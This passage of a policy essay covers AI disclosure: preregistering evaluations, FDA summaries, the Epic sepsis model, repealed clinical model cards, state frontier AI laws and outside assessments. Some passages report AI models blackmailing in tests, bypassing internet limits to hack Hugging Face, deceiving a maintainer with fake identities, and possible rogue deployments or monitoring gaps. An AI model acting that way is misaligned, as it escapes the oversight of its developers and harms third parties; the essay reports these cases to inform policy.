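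Developers can also remove the dangerous details from a document and publish the rest. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's promise to release key evaluation materials "with sensitive information removed". Anthropic's policy scored 90% for sharing results with relevant parties, but it scored 50% for replication by outsiders because it did not require such replication.

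Competition gives companies a reason to hide bad news, but Smith explains that they may also withhold favourable information if it would help rivals too. For example, a developer that finds a cheaper training method may not want to describe it. Trade secrecy is therefore a plausible innocent explanation for silence about training data and methods. It is a less plausible explanation for withholding a poor bias score, because rivals could copy little from the score but could use it in their advertising. The best evidence that competition motivates withholding is still the Hugging Face leaderboard study, though it could not establish cause.

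Developers can reasonably fear hostile coverage after the headlines about blackmail by Claude Opus 4. A developer might also withhold a result from an artificial scenario because readers could easily misunderstand it. In that case, the company should be willing to publish the result once it has written a proper explanation.

**When buyers rarely read the documents**, every other cost matters more. In the example with a $10 disclosure cost, suppose only some buyers check whether a seller has published anything, and the others pay $50 regardless. If half of buyers check, publishing earns the seller only half as much, and the threshold doubles from 20 to 40. If a fifth check, the threshold reaches 100 and nobody publishes. Direct evidence on how many customers read system cards is lacking, though the length of the cards suggests that few read them in full. A developer may also leave out a result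 because no customer has asked about it, without considering whether it looks bad.

### What happened when heart trials had to be registered

Medicine offers evidence on what happens when researchers must state their plans in public. A trial registry such as ClinicalTrials.gov records a study's purpose and its primary outcome, the main result used to judge the treatment. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart and circulatory disease. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded all of them, and each had direct costs of more than $500,000 a year.

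| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Significant benefit on the primary outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |

Kaplan and Irvin suggest that researchers on the earlier trials could measure many outcomes and then emphasise the most successful one. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If their researchers had been free to choose the main result afterwards, the later success rate might have looked much like the earlier one.

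Some other explanations for this large fall don't fit. Researchers compared the treatment with a placebo about as often in both periods. Companies contributed money or drugs to 23 of the later trials, which should have favoured positive results. Earlier trials more often measured indirect outcomes, such as blood pressure or artery width, which may be easier to improve. But the fall also appears in trials whose primary outcome, judging by the paper's descriptions, was death or a clinical event such as a stroke. Among these, 7 of 14 earlier trials showed a benefit, compared with 1 of 21 later ones.

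Kaplan and Irvin say that their design can't establish cause. Every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, so the comparison can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes around 2000. Ordinary medical care improved, which made it harder for a new treatment to show an additional benefit, and the institute became more involved in running the trials.

Another doubt is that 18 of the 25 later trials first received funding before 2000, when ClinicalTrials.gov opened. Their researchers registered them after the work began but before publishing the results. Registration could still have stopped them from changing the primary outcome at the end, but some may already have fixed it in an internal plan. The study is therefore suggestive evidence that registration changes what researchers report, but the fall from 57% to 8% probably overstates the effect.

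### Proposals to register AI evaluations

AI researchers have even more freedom to choose a result after seeing the data. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) showed this by testing whether language models exhibit anchoring, the tendency for an estimate to move towards a number mentioned beforehand. Across 2,430 combinations of model, instructions, question and other settings, the results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the opposite direction. A researcher could pick three models from different companies, report that all three behaved like people, and make the finding look robust.

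Vaccaro proposes a registration form on which researchers record the exact model version, the full prompts, the settings, the main outcome and the rules for excluding answers. They would also disclose how many prompts and models they tried while preparing the experiment. This disclosure is especially useful because a trial run takes seconds and costs pennies, so researchers can easily do many. Vaccaro also cites evidence that preregistered studies in other fields report smaller effects and more null results, though researchers who choose to preregister may be more careful anyway.

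Other proposals cover different parts of the process:

- *PREP-Eval v1.0*, a step-by-step protocol for AI evaluations, ends with a report that explains every departure from the registered plan.
- The Evaluation Cards from Reuel and colleagues ask whether the people who built a benchmark published their plan first, including how they would select its tasks.
- *Reproducibility* (2025) argues for compulsory preregistration and notes that AI research venues did not require it. It acknowledges that preregistration can cause stress and make projects take longer.
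- *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists selective reporting as a threat, with the example of a team that runs three trials and publishes only the successful one.

Outside research teams can already practise strict registration. For *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), the researchers fixed their predictions, prompts, pass marks and scoring scripts before collecting the main data from three leading models. They identified each version of the plan by a SHA-256 hash, a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file.

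A bigger difficulty is that someone can run an AI test secretly and register it afterwards. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose that researchers who use language models to analyse data register their method and then run it on the next suitable model to be released. Because that model doesn't exist when they register, the researchers can't have adjusted their settings to suit it.

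The researchers tried this with 20 models and 11 combinations of prompts and settings, on two tasks where they knew the right answer. In the first, the models looked for AI-written text among peer reviews from 2020, all of which the researchers presumed were written by humans. In the second, the models judged which of two days' meals had fewer calories, and the correct answer should have been the second day about half the time. A combination that produced a false finding on one model failed to do so on the next in 73.9% of cases on the first task and 72.7% on the second.

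Some of that protection comes from repeating a noisy test. On the calorie task, a false finding meant choosing the second day at least 53% of the time. A model guessing at random on 100 pairs would reach that threshold about 31% of the time, so a repeat would fail about 69% of the time even if the settings had no influence. But removing lucky results is part of the purpose. The team also registered its own experiment in advance. Six of the seven combinations that had produced a false finding on the previous model failed to produce one on the next, Grok 4.20.

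Registering tests in advance is hard to apply to AI developers, because they have a new model before anyone else and can test it before registering anything. A developer could register its list of tests and settings before training starts, but outsiders would have to trust the developer about when training began. An evaluator that controls the test questions could solve this by recording every attempt, as Arena could for the model variants it tests privately.

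Developers may also object that a public plan would reveal secrets. *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* points out that some safety work will stay private, and that a registry could draw attention to dangerous research, either by listing it or by leaving noticeable gaps. A developer could reduce both problems by registering only a fingerprint of each plan, with a general label such as "bias test", and revealing the plan later. If it registered ten plans and published results for three, buyers would know that seven were missing.

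## Disclosure rules for clinical AI

US health care has tried two legal duties to disclose the weaknesses of AI products. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a summary for each AI medical device it authorises, but these summaries leave out much of what a hospital would want to know. Since January 2025, companies that sell certified hospital record systems have also had to show users 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply, including its known risks. The government is abolishing this requirement from 28 December 2026.

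### The Epic sepsis model

In sepsis, the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic record systems, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

In 2021 a team led by Andrew Wong published an independent test, and the model did worse than earlier reports had suggested. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* gives three of the results:

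- The sensitivity was 33%, so the model missed about 67 of every 100 patients who developed sepsis.
- The positive predictive value was 12%, so about seven in eight of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis.
- The area under the curve was 0.63. If someone picks one patient who develops sepsis and one who doesn't, the model gives the first a higher score 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

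Other hospitals got very different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports areas under the curve from 0.47, worse than guessing, to 0.83.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests several reasons why Epic's results differed from outsiders'. The model used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise after a doctor had already suspected an infection. The comparison also relied on sepsis labels that were not based on clinical criteria, and the model did not transfer well between hospitals.

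Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using its own past records. Wong and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. For the last two rows, they set each system's alert threshold so the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve, Epic's figures for three sites | Not given | 0.83–0.86 |
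| Area under the curve, four outside health systems | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Not given | 14–37 |

Epic's figures for the new version proved largely accurate, but a hospital could not have used them to work out how many false alarms to expect. At the University of Michigan, about 41 of every 1,000 encounters counted as sepsis cases. The model flagged 25 of those, along with about 163 patients who did not have sepsis. Only 13% of flagged patients had the condition, despite the model's respectable area under the curve of 0.82.

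The 60% figure also excludes some patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if the patient had no blood count yet, and they excluded anyone who met the criteria for sepsis in that time. This removed between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases. The share was highest at Michigan, so the model gave an early warning in only about 42% of all sepsis cases there. The exclusion is defensible because a prediction adds little for someone who arrives already ill, but a hospital needs to know about it to interpret the sensitivity figure.

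The researchers got Epic's accuracy figures from a video meeting with two Epic employees in February 2025. Epic may have given its customers the same figures privately, but other outsiders can't check what was said in a meeting. The first version's limitations still matter. Epic reported in August 2025 that more than 100 organisations still used that version, while 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, used the second.

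### What FDA summaries leave out

Most AI devices reach the US market through the FDA's 510(k) route. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* explains that the manufacturer must show that its product is substantially equivalent to an existing one, but does not have to run a new trial of whether it helps patients. The existing product may also have had little clinical testing. The manufacturer normally writes the public summary for a device cleared this way, so the summary is closer to a first-party report than its place on a government website suggests.

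*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined the reporting for 691 devices cleared between 1995 and 2023, nearly 97% of them through the 510(k) route. This is how many had each kind of information:

| Information reported | Devices | Share of 691 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of study | 368 | 53.3% |
| Number of patients or samples | 323 | 46.7% |
| Whether the data were collected before or after the study began | 305 | 44.1% |
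| Where the study took place | 127 | 18.4% |
| Any assessment of bias | 60 | 8.7% |
| Demographic characteristics | 31 | 4.5% |

A separate review of 692 devices found much the same pattern. According to *Transforming medical device clinical trials with agentic AI*, the review found detailed performance results for 46.1% of the devices, data on race or ethnicity for 3.6%, and a linked peer-reviewed publication for 1.9%.

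Hospitals were therefore far more likely to learn how well a device performed than whether it performed equally well for different patients. Some gaps may be reasonable, since patients' race probably matters less for software that measures organ size than for software that examines skin. But the study site matters for almost any device, as the sepsis model shows, and more than four-fifths of the devices had no information about it.

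When an FDA summary leaves something out, the manufacturer may still have reported it to the FDA in its confidential application, so the regulator may know about a weakness that the hospital doesn't. That explanation doesn't apply to information missing on Hugging Face. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* acknowledges that the FDA summaries may lack information that some readers need.

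Most of the studies that manufacturers did report were modest. The median sample size was 300, and of the 305 devices with information about data collection, 252 were tested only on existing data. Six had a randomised trial. Testing on existing data can be a sound way to check whether software finds a tumour on a scan, but it can't show whether doctors act on the result or whether patients do better.

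### Marketing that went beyond the clearance

The summaries also let outsiders check whether a company advertises something the FDA did not clear. *Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance of Artificial Intelligence* (Clark, Kim and Aphinyanaphongs, 2023) compared the summaries of 119 software-based devices with their marketing. It classed 96 devices as consistent, 8 as "contentious" and 15 as "discrepant". Some companies marketed devices as using AI or machine learning when the FDA had not cleared them for it.

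Clark and colleagues checked whether each device's marketing and clearance agreed about AI, not whether the device worked as well as advertised, so their finding is narrower than exaggerated accuracy. Some of the 15 mismatches could also come from incomplete summaries. Nearly half of AI devices have no reported study type, so a manufacturer might also have described its algorithm to the FDA but left the description out of the summary. And since marketing and clearance were consistent for four-fifths of the devices, the study is weak evidence that misleading marketing is the norm.

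### The 31 facts

The second disclosure duty came from HTI-1, a rule the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) published in January 2024. It applied to record systems with ONC certification. Certification is voluntary, but Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based doctors used certified systems.

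ONC called the 31 facts "source attributes", though many people called them a model card. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on the rule and its repeal, describes what the attributes covered. The right-hand column gives an example of how each group could help a hospital considering a sepsis alert.

| What the developer had to provide | What a hospital could learn |
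|---|---|
| Who built the tool and who paid for it | Whether someone profits from a particular recommendation |
| Intended use and patients | Whether the tool is meant for children as well as adults |
| Known risks and limits | Whether it often misses patients who arrive already ill |
| Training data | Whether those patients resemble the hospital's own |
| Validation and performance | Whether anyone tested it outside the hospitals that supplied the data |
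| Maintenance and monitoring | Whether anyone will notice if its accuracy falls |

HTI-1's requirement to describe known risks and limits is unusually direct. A careful reader may be able to infer a weakness from the test results in an FDA summary, but HTI-1 required the developer to state it. Developers also had to manage the risks of their predictive tools and keep the information up to date.

The company that sold the record system had to supply the information for tools that came with it. DLA Piper's *HHS finalizes significant changes to the ONC Health IT Certification Program* (2023) notes that the rule did not cover software that a health system built only for its own use. It also did not apply to uncertified products. A hospital could therefore have all the required information for one sepsis alert and none for another that its own staff had written.

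The rule was weakest for tools from other companies. ONC had proposed that record systems should clearly tell users when another party's information was unavailable, but Healthcare IT News' *ASTP finalizes just part of HTI-2* quotes the agency saying it had not adopted this requirement. So a doctor might see nothing about a tool's risks and not be told that anything was missing. In economic models of disclosure, buyers hold silence against a seller only if they notice it, so this requirement could have mattered more than several of the 31 facts.

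### Whether anyone read them

ONC justified the repeal partly by arguing that clinicians rarely opened the model cards while treating patients. This is plausible, because a doctor who has just received an urgent alert is unlikely to stop and read about training data. It was also fair to examine whether clinicians used the cards during treatment, because AHIMA (2024), an association for people who manage health records, summarised the rule as requiring developers to display the information directly to end users.

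Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of comments opposed ONC's proposal to remove the requirement. Some said the cards' real audience is the hospital staff who buy software, approve it and monitor its safety. A purchasing committee might open a card once, before a tool goes live, and use it to reject the product or restrict its use, which a count of doctors' clicks would not show.

Better evidence would come from asking hospitals whether they received all 31 facts, who read them and whether any decision changed. Published evidence of that kind is lacking, and there was little time to collect it because the duty took effect in January 2025 and ONC proposed removing it that December. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that the agency cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, but that may mean only that nobody had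 measured the utility.

### The repeal

The proposal to remove the model cards was part of a larger deregulatory rule, HTI-5. ONC first proposed eliminating 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revising seven, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). The final rule of October 2026 eliminated only 14. The agency had significantly scaled back its plans, according to Landi's *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (2026), but it still removed the model cards. Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026) describes a complete removal of both the 31 facts and the risk management duties.

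ONC also argued that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. The agency's head, Tom Keane, said certification should "establish the floor healthcare needs without becoming the ceiling".

The EHR Association, which represents makers of record systems, called the original HTI-1 rule an important step but objected from the start that developers had too little time to build and test the changes (*Concerns and uncertainty in the wake of sweeping HTI-1 rule*, Electronic Health Reporter). It welcomed several parts of the final HTI-5 rule, though its short statement did not mention model cards (EHR Association, 2026).

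The cost argument is hard to assess. ONC expects savings with a present value of $1.55 billion, or about $108 million a year, but those figures cover the whole rule and don't separate out the cost of the model cards. Developers had also already paid much of the cost of the first version, since they had to comply by the end of 2024, though they would still have had to keep the information current.

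The argument that the FDA can take over is weaker. Many of the decision-support tools in record systems fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices, so Nonalgorithmic concludes that only the discrimination rule will apply to them. Mondaq's *HHS proposes rule to deregulate health IT and advance AI interoperability* calls the model cards some of the only federal transparency safeguards for AI in health care. Even when the FDA reviews a tool, the agency's public summary may omit facts that HTI-1 required.

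ONC's best argument, that clinicians rarely read the cards, supports a smaller change than the one it made. The agency could have stopped requiring companies to display the information at the bedside but still required them to give it to the hospital. That would have saved some of the design work and kept a written record that the hospital could later compare with the tool's performance.

### Which format produces specific limitations

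A hospital could learn about a clinical tool's limitations from three kinds of document: a compulsory set of fields, a summary published by a regulator and a voluntary card. The Coalition for Health AI, a non-profit that includes health systems and technology companies, offers one such card.

The closest evidence on voluntary disclosure comes from *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, which scored the public documentation of 14 medical imaging products. Scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9% of the available points. All 14 companies specified what data went into the product and what came out. Only seven summarised the method, five said where the training data came from, and three explained how people had labelled the data. Products with no scientific publications had the lowest scores, which suggests that much of the useful detail reached the public because a journal required it. An earlier review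 of 100 AI products on the European market found peer-reviewed information about performance for only 36.

| Source | Who writes it | What it produced |
|---|---|---|
| HTI-1 fields | The seller of the record system | A direct request for known risks, but little public evidence of what sellers wrote |
| FDA summary | Usually the manufacturer | Mostly blanks on bias, demographics and study sites |
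| Voluntary public documentation | The manufacturer | Basic specifications for every product, and much less on training data |
| Outside test of the Epic model | Researchers at health systems | False alarms, thresholds and excluded patients at each health system |

The FDA summaries provide the clearest record of missing information. The audits mostly counted whether information was present, so they can't show how often manufacturers used stock phrases. HTI-1 was the best designed to elicit specific limitations, but it required companies to disclose them to their users, not to the public, so researchers could not download thousands of disclosures as they did with model cards from Hugging Face. Some companies may have answered the question about known risks with a stock phrase such as "clinical judgment is required".

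Hospitals that tested the sepsis model on their own patients reported its most specific limitations. Disclosure can't fully replace local testing, because the model needed a threshold score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare to catch the same share of cases. Epic could not have known every hospital's threshold in advance, but a developer can warn that the threshold varies and publish the range. Smaller hospitals, which may have no data scientists, depend much more on such warnings.

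Government checks can also reveal limitations that sellers have not disclosed, if the results become public. Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for older people, has been testing AI in six states to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic describes records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. They show that in the first three months of the test, the government sent four of the six AI companies compliance demands, which it did not announce, over problems including late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials.

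In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests. Clinicians reviewed the rest and approved about 58% of them, which raised the total to 84%. The AI wasn't necessarily wrong each time, since a system may be designed to pass doubtful cases to a person. But the companies earn part of their pay from savings on denied treatment, so patients and doctors would want to see that 58% figure, which came out only through a lawsuit.

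From 28 December, a hospital that wants the 31 facts will have to ask for them. Nonalgorithmic recommends writing them into the purchase contract and requiring new answers whenever the developer updates the model. A large hospital group may have enough bargaining power to insist on this, but a small rural hospital may have to accept whatever the seller offers, even though it is less able to test the tool itself.

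## Frontier AI laws and outside assessment

The federal government is abolishing its disclosure rule for clinical AI, but three states have passed laws that require developers of the most capable models to publish some of what they know about risk. California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect a year later. All three focus on catastrophes, so a developer can comply fully and still leave out most limitations an ordinary customer would want to know about.

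### What California requires at release

SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a "frontier model", defined as a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, including later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties apply to "large" developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The full text is in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, under *California SB 53* (2025).

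A developer must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must give its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, the intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps they took under their risk framework. A system card that contains all of this counts as the report.

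A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of these:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
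- a model escaping the control of its developer or user

This definition would not cover a model that drops the word "not" from dosage instructions, even if the model harmed hundreds of patients over a year. It also would not cover false legal citations or a classifier that works worse for Black children. This table shows which duties cover more than catastrophes and who gets the information.

| What the developer or its staff provide | Subject | Who sees it |
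|---|---|---|
| Seven basic facts, including intended uses and restrictions | The model in general | The public |
| Summaries of risk assessments and their results | Catastrophic risk | The public |
| Risk framework | Catastrophic risk | The public, with redactions |
| Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Catastrophic risk | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
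| Reports of critical safety incidents | Certain deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm and deception by a model | The same office; the public gets anonymised totals from 2027 |
| Employees' reports to the state | Catastrophic dangers and breaches of the law | The Attorney General; the public gets anonymised totals from 2027 |

For limitations in general, the transparency report is much weaker than the model card that Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2018. A developer can describe intended uses and restrictions without giving any test results. For example, it might tell users not to rely on the model for medical advice but omit how often the model's medical answers are wrong.

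The law is much stronger on catastrophic risk because it requires large developers to summarise results. This addresses a gap, since most companies in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index published no risk results at release. Developers still decide how detailed the summary is. They must also state how far outside evaluators took part, but they can comply by saying that none did.

### Frameworks, false statements and redactions

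A large developer's risk framework must cover ten subjects, including the capability levels the developer considers dangerous, its safeguards, its security for unreleased models and its response to incidents. The state doesn't set the danger levels or approve the safeguards, but a developer must follow the framework it publishes. It can later weaken its commitments, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

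SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they follow their frameworks. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The ban could apply to a half-truth, such as a report that describes one test of weapons risk as reassuring but omits a second that went badly. It doesn't apply to exaggerated claims about coding or factual accuracy, which remain a matter for consumer law.

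Developers may redact published documents only to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe the kind of information they removed and explain why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Readers can then at least see that information is missing, which is rarely possible with a voluntary system card.

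Only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. That maximum is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face it. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller company that published no transparency report would break the law without facing this fine.

The protections for employees may matter more, because usually only people inside a company can tell whether it ran a test and withheld the result. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against safety staff who report a breach of the law or a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. These provisions would give little help to an employee who knew the company had hidden a bad bias result, since the law doesn't require the company to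 publish it.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York copied most of California's disclosure rules. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the two laws require identical frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk the same way. The laws differ mainly in oversight. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, so the state may later ask for more detail than California does.

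| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with some duties from January 2028 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and, for incidents, the Attorney General |
| Compulsory yearly audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

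Illinois went further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that advocates had wanted audits in the two earlier laws but did not get them. Illinois developers will also have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026), compared with 15 days in California. The audit and framework duties both start in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

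The law firm Cooley, in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), describes the audit as part of a shift from self-reported compliance to independent verification. That is true, but the audit's scope is fairly narrow. It covers "compliance with the requirements of this Section", which include matters such as the framework, so an auditor could correctly find that a company had fully complied with a vague framework. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the law also has rules on the auditor's access and on publishing the results, so the public should learn more than whether an audit took place.

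The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter send the EU's AI Office their risk framework and a report on each covered model. They publish summaries only when needed to assess or reduce large-scale risks. The AI Office may therefore know about a weakness that customers can't read about, as the FDA may with medical devices.

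The Code also goes further than California and New York on outside testing. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that the Code requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models. This requirement has some exceptions, but California only requires developers to describe their approach to using outside evaluators.

### Whether reporting changed in the first year

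No published study appears to have graded developers' reports from before and after January 2026 on the same scale. The available evidence consists of individual cases. OpenAI and xAI each released a well-known model without a card in 2025, but both had improved by autumn 2026. The Future of Life Institute also found that five large developers had fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached.

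SB 53's supporters would have hoped for these changes, but the changes are weak evidence that the law had an effect. The companies were also preparing for European rules, and people had already complained about the missing cards, so some improvement was likely even without the law.

SB 53 might not have prevented the lapses of 2025. OpenAI said it didn't write a system card for GPT-4.1 because the model wasn't at the frontier. Under the law, whether a model is at the frontier depends on the computing power used to train it. Developers often keep that figure secret, so an outsider may be unable to tell whether a missing report is a violation. Google called its first Gemini 2.5 Pro release experimental, and SB 53 exempts sharing a model with outsiders mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it. Each company also explains in its own framework how it decides when an update is large enough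 to need a new report.

A better study would grade the same companies' reports from 2025 and 2026 on the 0–3 depth scale that Reuel and colleagues used for social impacts. It would compare reporting on catastrophic risk, which California's SB 53 covers, with reporting on bias, which it doesn't. If only the reporting on catastrophic risk improved, new legal duties would be a plausible cause, though the study could not easily separate the effect of SB 53 from that of the European Code.

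Some effects of the law may not show up in such a study. A developer might test its internal models more carefully because it has to send California a summary every three months, but those summaries are confidential. The first public totals on incidents and employee reports are not due until 2027.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, compares the three state laws. It argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and elsewhere, presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check the companies' claims.

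Outside checks on developers are still limited. As passed in 2025, SB 53 gives no state agency express power to test a model or enter a developer's offices. The Carnegie report calls for a stronger system of evaluation and better information on serious incidents. Its contributors know the subject well but have close ties to the field. One of its writers has since joined the California office that receives reports under SB 53, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

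### The incidents SB 53 did not cover

In 2026, OpenAI models bypassed limits on internet access during internal testing and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article on the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

The law's definition of a critical safety incident helps to explain why. It has four categories:

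- access to a model's weights, or changes to or theft of them, without permission, if someone dies or is injured
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control over a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

The last category is the closest to the Hugging Face case, but its conditions are strict. The Mythos 5 incident would also be hard to fit in, because that model used fake identities against a software maintainer and the law covers only deception of the model's own developer.

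Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, called it a mistake that the law did not cover the OpenAI hack. He had earlier written a tougher bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. An analysis for the California State Assembly described SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor" and its approach as very light-touch.

A lower threshold would give the state more information but do little for customers, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law and the yearly summary will be anonymised. The most important bad news of SB 53's first year was the Hugging Face and Mythos 5 incidents. The public learned about them because the companies or outside investigators published accounts, so the law deserves little credit for their disclosure.

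### What outside assessors can see

Disclosure laws let the developer choose most of the tests and write the summary. An outside assessor can investigate questions the developer would rather avoid, but it needs enough access to answer them and permission to publish what it finds.

METR's pilot in February and March 2026 is the broadest example so far. The non-profit examined whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and to private information about how it used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have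 made them highly robust. SB 53 did not require any of the four companies to seek this assessment.

Assessors learn more when they can work inside the company. Charnock and colleagues call this an embedded assessment, in which outsiders get roughly the same access to systems, staff and documents as an employee doing similar work. During three weeks at Anthropic, a METR researcher found that changing a single setting could relabel an agent's activity so that the monitoring system ignored it. The researcher also found a bug that left some agents unmonitored, which Anthropic fixed in less than 24 hours. An outsider who could only send the model questions would almost certainly have missed both faults.

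Access was poorer in the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked on site at OpenAI for six days in July and August, instead of the two they had initially planned, but they could not question the model involved or examine the relevant infrastructure data directly. They had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

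Both visits took place because the company agreed to them. Charnock and colleagues warn that a developer may invite assessors when it expects good findings, so the published assessments would give too favorable a picture of the industry. They would rather have assessors present continuously, like the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has promised an outside team ongoing access, with desks, laptops and permissions like those of the company's own risk staff. OpenAI's Sam Altman later promised assessors the kind of access employees have.

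Continuous access has its own risk, because assessors who spend years in a company's offices may come to like the staff or hope for a job there. Charnock and colleagues suggest that assessors disclose their conflicts of interest, rotate between companies and wait before joining one they have assessed. Rotation is difficult because few people have the necessary skills.

### Who controls publication

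Charnock and colleagues set out four options for publishing an assessment. In an invented example, an assessor finds that a company's monitoring system missed 34 of 100 planted attacks.

| Option | What the public would learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No information | Nothing | No public pressure to fix the fault |
| A statement that the review took place | "An assessor examined the monitoring system in May" | Readers may take the visit as a sign of approval |
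| A summary report | The system missed a substantial share of attacks, with the assessor's access, main doubts and recommendations | Readers can't examine the evidence |
| A detailed report | It missed 34 of 100, with the test methods, evidence and unresolved questions | More risk of exposing secrets or helping attackers |

The second option could have some effect, even though it looks almost worthless, because it would let a sceptical customer ask why the findings were never published. It would work only if companies had to make the statement every time, whatever the assessor found.

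METR's pilot lacked that safeguard. A company could leave silently at any point before it approved the use of its private information, so readers can't tell whether another developer joined and then withdrew. The terms for the companies that stayed were unusually good compared with earlier assessments. They could redact or anonymise their own private information but had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made minor edits.

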